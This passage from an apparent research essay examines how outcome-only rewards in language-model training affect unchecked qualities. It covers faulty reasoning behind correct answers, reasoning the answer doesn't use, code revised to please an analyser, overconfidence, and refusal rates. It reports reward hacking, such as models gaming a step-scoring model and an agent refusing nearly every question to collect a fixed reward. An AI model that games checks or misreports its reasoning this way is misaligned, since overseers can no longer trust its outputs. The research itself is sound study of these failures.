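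But reacting to a price is only part of the piece-rate story, in which rewarding one task also reduces effort on another. In the reviewing experiment, every lookup took 3 minutes however many the reviewer had already made. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's separable case, in which a stronger incentive to check one figure doesn't reduce the incentive to check another. In the team game, an agent had to choose between its own question and its teammate's safety, but only because the rules allowed one action per turn. Malenfant varied the price of information and the reward for the team's success but kept the reward for the agent's own question at 0.35. Raising that reward from zero would have been closer to introducing a piece rate.

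Neither experiment had a checker that overlooked a particular kind of error. The reviewer's prompt set the same 10-hour penalty for any wrong figure, and the game's prompts listed everything that counted towards the agents' payoff. It remains untested whether checking for one kind of error makes a model put less effort into avoiding another.

A small change to the reviewing task could test this. The prompt would ask for a correct brief but state a penalty only for errors in the six revenue and income figures, not for errors in the three profit margins. A control group would get the same instructions with no penalty. If each reviewer could make only six lookups, the control group might spread them evenly and use two on margins, while reviewers facing the penalty would have reason to use all six on revenue and income. If lookups were unlimited and each took no more effort than the last, the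 penalty should make no difference to how often reviewers check the margins. If they still checked the margins less than the control group did, that would suggest a limited willingness to make an effort, or a learned habit of attending only to what someone will check.

Researchers would then need to repeat the comparison with training in place of the stated penalty. They would reward one copy of the model for getting the six figures right, and train a control copy on the same briefs with a reward that didn't depend on accuracy. They would log each lookup on the tool server to see whether the first copy checked the margins less often than the control.

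## What happens to reasoning when only the answer is checked

Ordinary training on mathematics closely resembles the experiment with the unpenalised profit margins. RLVR checks the last line of a model's output against an answer key but doesn't check the chain of thought above it, so it catches a wrong step only when that step makes the answer wrong. If a model avoids wrong answers by taking less care elsewhere, the reasoning behind its right answers should therefore get worse.

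### An early measurement

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues looked for this effect in a 70-billion-parameter model that answered school mathematics questions. They trained the model to imitate human-written solutions, then had it sample new ones and trained it to imitate those with the right final answer. Human annotators read solutions that had reached the right answer and marked the first serious mistake in each. One solution reached the correct answer, that a man needs 12 face masks, but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

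Selecting for right answers cut the rate of wrong ones from 22.3% to 20.2%. Among the right answers, the share with a faulty step went from 11.4% to 12.1%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 21 fewer wrong answers and about 8 more right answers with faulty reasoning, although 2 of those 8 would have appeared at the old rate because more answers were right. The change from 11.4% to 12.1% wasn't statistically significant. The annotators also disagreed a great deal, and the 12.1% would be 4.6% if both of them had to object and 19.6% if one objection were enough.

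Another of their results looks like spillover from checked answers to unchecked steps. The researchers trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human marks on the steps 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. When they used it to choose among 96 sampled solutions, the share of right answers with a faulty step fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that mathematics may be a favourable case, because a wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the result.

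### Why an answer key can favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this link between steps and answers into a theorem. Let p be the share of a model's answers that rest on correct reasoning, meaning reasoning that is both accurate and complete. Correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning with probability β. The theorem has two assumptions:

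1. Correct reasoning succeeds more often, so α > β.
2. Each group of sampled answers is large enough to give reliable averages, and includes both right and wrong answers.

The average reward in a group is then

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

An answer's advantage in GRPO is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation σ, so the expected advantages are

correct reasoning: (α − μ) / σ = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

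faulty reasoning: (β − μ) / σ = −p(α − β) / σ.

The first is positive and the second negative. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though nothing has examined it.

In the earlier example with three strategies, careful work produced 40% of the answers. Those answers passed 90% of the time, while the other answers passed 30% of the time. This gives careful answers an expected advantage of 0.72 and the others an expected advantage of −0.48.

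The proof assumes only that correct reasoning is associated with right answers. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" with "long" in the same argument to explain why models write longer answers as training goes on.

### A shortcut inside the average

β is an average over every kind of faulty reasoning, so it can hide a shortcut that often passes. In the example, the shortcut passed 80% of the time, so under the growth rule for strategies it spread at first, along with careful work.

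When the shortcut passes 95% of the time instead, faulty answers overall still do worse than careful ones at first. The theorem's first assumption therefore holds, and careful work grows from 40% of answers to about 71%. By then little sloppy work remains, so nearly all the faulty answers come from the shortcut. That pushes β above α, and careful work starts to decline.

Wen and colleagues expect β, the chance that faulty reasoning reaches a right answer, to fall during training as models lose their spurious associations. But selection among kinds of faulty reasoning pushes β up, because the kinds that pass most often last longest. The researchers accept that α, the same chance for correct reasoning, can fail to exceed β when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce the bias.

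### Counting sound solutions

Researchers often report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. Wen and colleagues introduced a stricter version, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. If D of G sampled attempts meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (number of ways to choose K of the other G − D attempts) / (number of ways to choose K of all G).

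With 2 sound solutions among 10 attempts and K = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

The researchers compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. A smaller model judged each chain of thought several times, and they checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. On ordinary Pass@K, the original model caught up with the RLVR-trained one as K grew and sometimes overtook it. Other researchers had concluded from this pattern that RLVR only makes a model produce its existing solutions more often.

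On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed well ahead at every K up to 1,024 on questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The 2025 questions came out after the model's pretraining data was collected, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. RLVR made less difference on two easier sets of questions, and none on a set with many physics problems.

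The researchers also repeated the training and tracked the model's reasoning throughout. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose throughout the run. But after 180 steps, when the model got most of the easier training questions right on nearly every attempt, a substantial share of those right answers still had faulty reasoning.

The share of right answers reached by sound reasoning can rise even as the number of uncaught errors rises. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right, 10 of them by correct reasoning, and after training gets 80 right, 60 of them by correct reasoning. The share of right answers with sound reasoning has risen from 50% to 75%, but the number with faulty reasoning has doubled from 10 to 20. The model has not become less careful, because if every wrong answer contains a faulty step, the total number of faulty solutions has fallen from 90 to 40, of which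 20 happen to end in the right answer. To measure care, researchers would have to grade the reasoning in wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Right answers by unsound routes

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model by checking only its final answers. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the model's reasoning, after confirming that its judgments usually agreed with those of human experts. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 question, the model found at least one sound solution for 26.7% of the questions. The pass rate was 31.2 percentage points higher when only the final answers were counted.

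The researchers sorted the faulty solutions into six kinds. In the most common, the model skipped a condition, for example by dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. In another, a false method happened to give the right answer, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. A "Miracle Step" is a jump to the right answer after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

To find out where Miracle Steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other faults. They suspect that the model memorized some answers during pretraining, though they describe the evidence as correlational. If they are right, the shortcut existed before RLVR began, and grading against an answer key could not discourage it.

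The experiment compares two ways of training without including the untrained model, so it shows a shortfall in reasoning but not displacement. Two other studies tracked reasoning during training, and neither found the decline that the piece-rate story predicts. In *FAPO* (2025), right answers with faulty reasoning were most common early on and became much rarer, though they never disappeared. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning failed to improve on a group of questions where models often reached right answers by poor reasoning.

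### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest evidence that reasoning can deteriorate. Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on each of 40 tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku, rewarding it only for the answer. They measured two properties of the model's chains of thought before and after training.

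The first is causal importance. The researchers cut a chain off after each token and make the model answer at once. Let pₖ be the probability it then gives to its eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The score is

(1/T) × the sum over k of JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

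The second is sufficiency. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and have another model derive an answer from the remaining reasoning, once with the original question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A low average means the reasoning is too vague to follow without the question.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy improved by less, sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks. But both measures also rose on hard competition mathematics, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose there from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

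Neither causal importance nor sufficiency measures reasoning errors. A model that can answer without reasoning can still write an error-free explanation, which scores zero for causal importance because it didn't affect the answer. A chain of reasoning can also score highly because a mistake in it determined the answer. Sufficiency doesn't test whether the steps are right either, since the second model has instructions to follow them exactly as written.

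Much of the reasoning that deteriorated was unnecessary. The researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer directly. Without reasoning, its accuracy was about 5 points higher on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points lower on the other tasks. In one extreme case, a model from another family was trained on a number puzzle and ended up writing only "reasoning process here", copied from its prompt, as its chain of thought. Nothing rewarded the reasoning and the answer didn't depend on it, so this looks like neglect, and there is no sign that the model was short of any resource.

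### Adding a reward for the reasoning

The most diagnostic experiment is the one in which Yu and colleagues rewarded the reasoning too. They trained the model with

reward = answer score + w × (causal importance or sufficiency),

where w sets the weight of the second term. Both measures improved whichever of them was in the reward, and the model finished about as accurate as it did with the answer reward alone.

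The reasoning changed when the reward did, which clearly meets the last of the three tests for a candidate budget. But if the two goals had shared a binding budget, accuracy should have fallen, as in the capped example with square-root quality. So either the model had unused budget or the same effort served both goals.

Several features of the experiment make this result less conclusive. The model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, but answer-only training had left its reasoning short and vague on many tasks, so it probably had plenty of tokens to spare. The result could be different for a long competition problem where the reasoning already filled the limit. Many of the tasks were also easy enough to solve without reasoning, so changing the reasoning could hardly have hurt the answers on those tasks. The models' small size, however, should have made a shortage of parameters more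 likely to show up.

The researchers also tried several weights and chose w = 1 because it improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy, so other weights may have reduced it. Three more runs with the causal-importance reward, at a weight of 0.8, again matched answer-only training by the end, though they learned more slowly at first. The second model made similar repeats for sufficiency too expensive.

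A model might also earn these rewards easily, for instance by restating the question in its reasoning so that the chain makes sense alone. Sufficiency still improved when the researchers removed such paraphrases, which resolves most of this concern. But neither reward requires the steps to be correct, and checking every step might take more effort than writing them out clearly.

Rewards that do depend on correct steps have given similar results. Mang and colleagues replaced the answer key with a reward model that scored each solution from 0 to 10 against a list of requirements for that problem. The share of AIME 2024 questions with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and the pass rate for answers alone also rose. The number of Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that made no difference to the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed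 to longer solutions having more places for mistakes. The model was doing more work in total, as an agent does when effort is penalized but not capped. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the requirements, so this reward carried much more information than an answer key, and the extra information could have hidden a downside.

*FAPO* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose when right answers with faulty reasoning earned the same reward as wrong answers, although the gains took longer to appear. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked on logic problems in which a statement is true, false or impossible to decide. They rewarded the model separately for its reasoning about each possibility and used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify the reasoning for "true" and "false". Across three models, average accuracy was 1.8% to 6.4% higher than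 with the strongest alternatives. Part of that gain may come from letting the models repair failed proofs when answering.

A shared budget isn't the only possible reason a reward for reasoning might reduce accuracy. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained models on a second model's scores for their reasoning steps, without checking the answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then got 31.2% of school mathematics questions right, compared with 71.1% after training on answers. A model with 7 billion parameters got 92.0% right, compared with 92.3%.

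The small model evidently had enough capacity, although a shortage of capacity would also produce a large loss in a small model and hardly any in a larger one. It scored 71.0% when Agrawal and colleagues used the step scores only on questions where every sampled answer was wrong, and the answer key everywhere else. Training on the step scores alone had taught it to write solutions that the scoring model rated highly. Those solutions averaged 0.51 from that scoring model and 0.03 from an independent one, while solutions from the researchers' full method averaged 0.20 and 0.14.

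### Code that passes its checks

Few studies of code that passes tests but would fail a review compare the same model with and without the pressure to pass. The database experiment does, and Yao and colleagues also ran it in reverse, basing the reward only on the flaw detector. The model then wrote safer code, but less of it worked. Each reward alone worsened the quality it didn't measure, whereas the combined reward had improved both.

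Kadam also studied pressure from a checker without training the model. In one technique, a model revised its code in response to issues flagged by an automatic analyser. This reduced the number of flagged issues more than sampling several programs and keeping the best one did. But a separate model that judged code quality rated the revised programs lower, whichever of the four models had written them.

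Revision also broke some programs. On a well-known set of short programming tasks, the share of programs that passed hidden tests fell by up to 9.9 percentage points, even though the revised code had to keep passing the visible tests. The loss didn't appear on contest problems newer than the models' training data. Kadam therefore thinks much of the loss is specific to the older tasks, which the models had probably seen before and could already solve almost perfectly.

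### Confidence and admitting ignorance

Checking answers against a key also doesn't measure how sure a model is. A well-calibrated model that is 70% confident is right about 70% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed an eight-billion-parameter model through RLVR and found that its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

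*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence q and adds a penalty for being wrong about it:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Claiming complete certainty earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. Under a plain answer key both would earn 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but training with the added term made it substantially better and kept accuracy high.

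*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that the existing methods it tested improved calibration but reduced accuracy. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trained confidence with its own gradient, instead of including it in the reward, and improved both calibration and accuracy in mathematics and code. If the two goals had to share a scarce resource, changing the training method shouldn't prevent the loss of accuracy so easily.

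The clearest loss is on questions that have no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems. After training, all four refused far less often on questions with missing or contradictory information, where the right response was "I don't know". The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The table gives the results after training for two seven-billion-parameter models, the second of which had already been trained to follow instructions.

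| | First model, answerable problems only | First model, 10% unanswerable | Second model, answerable problems only | Second model, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unanswerable mathematics questions | 1% | 73% | 2% | 90% |
| Refuses unanswerable factual questions | 1% | 94% | 9% | 99% |
| Correct on school mathematics | 90% | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Correct on a broad set of competition problems | 70% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
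| Correct on problems from a 2023 competition | 55% | 47% | 57% | 50% |

The reward can explain the original drop in refusals without any limited resource. On an answerable problem, a refusal always gets a reward of 0 and a guess sometimes gets 1, so the reward directly discourages refusing. The models then also refused less on questions where refusing was right. Training on unanswerable mathematics restored refusals on factual questions as well.

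Restoring refusals lowered accuracy somewhat. The largest drops were on the 2023 competition, which has only 40 problems, but accuracy on school mathematics also fell slightly. Replacing a tenth of the problems gave the models less practice at answering, so answering and refusing do compete for places in the training data. A model that refuses more often will also sometimes refuse a question it could have solved. The two goals then conflict over a single question, and more capacity or more tokens would help only by making the model better at telling which questions it can answer.

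Search agents, which look up information before answering, can learn to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led an agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. Refusing has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of a right answer is below 5%, so an agent with little skill can learn to refuse before it learns to search. It then makes too few attempts to learn that searching would have earned more.
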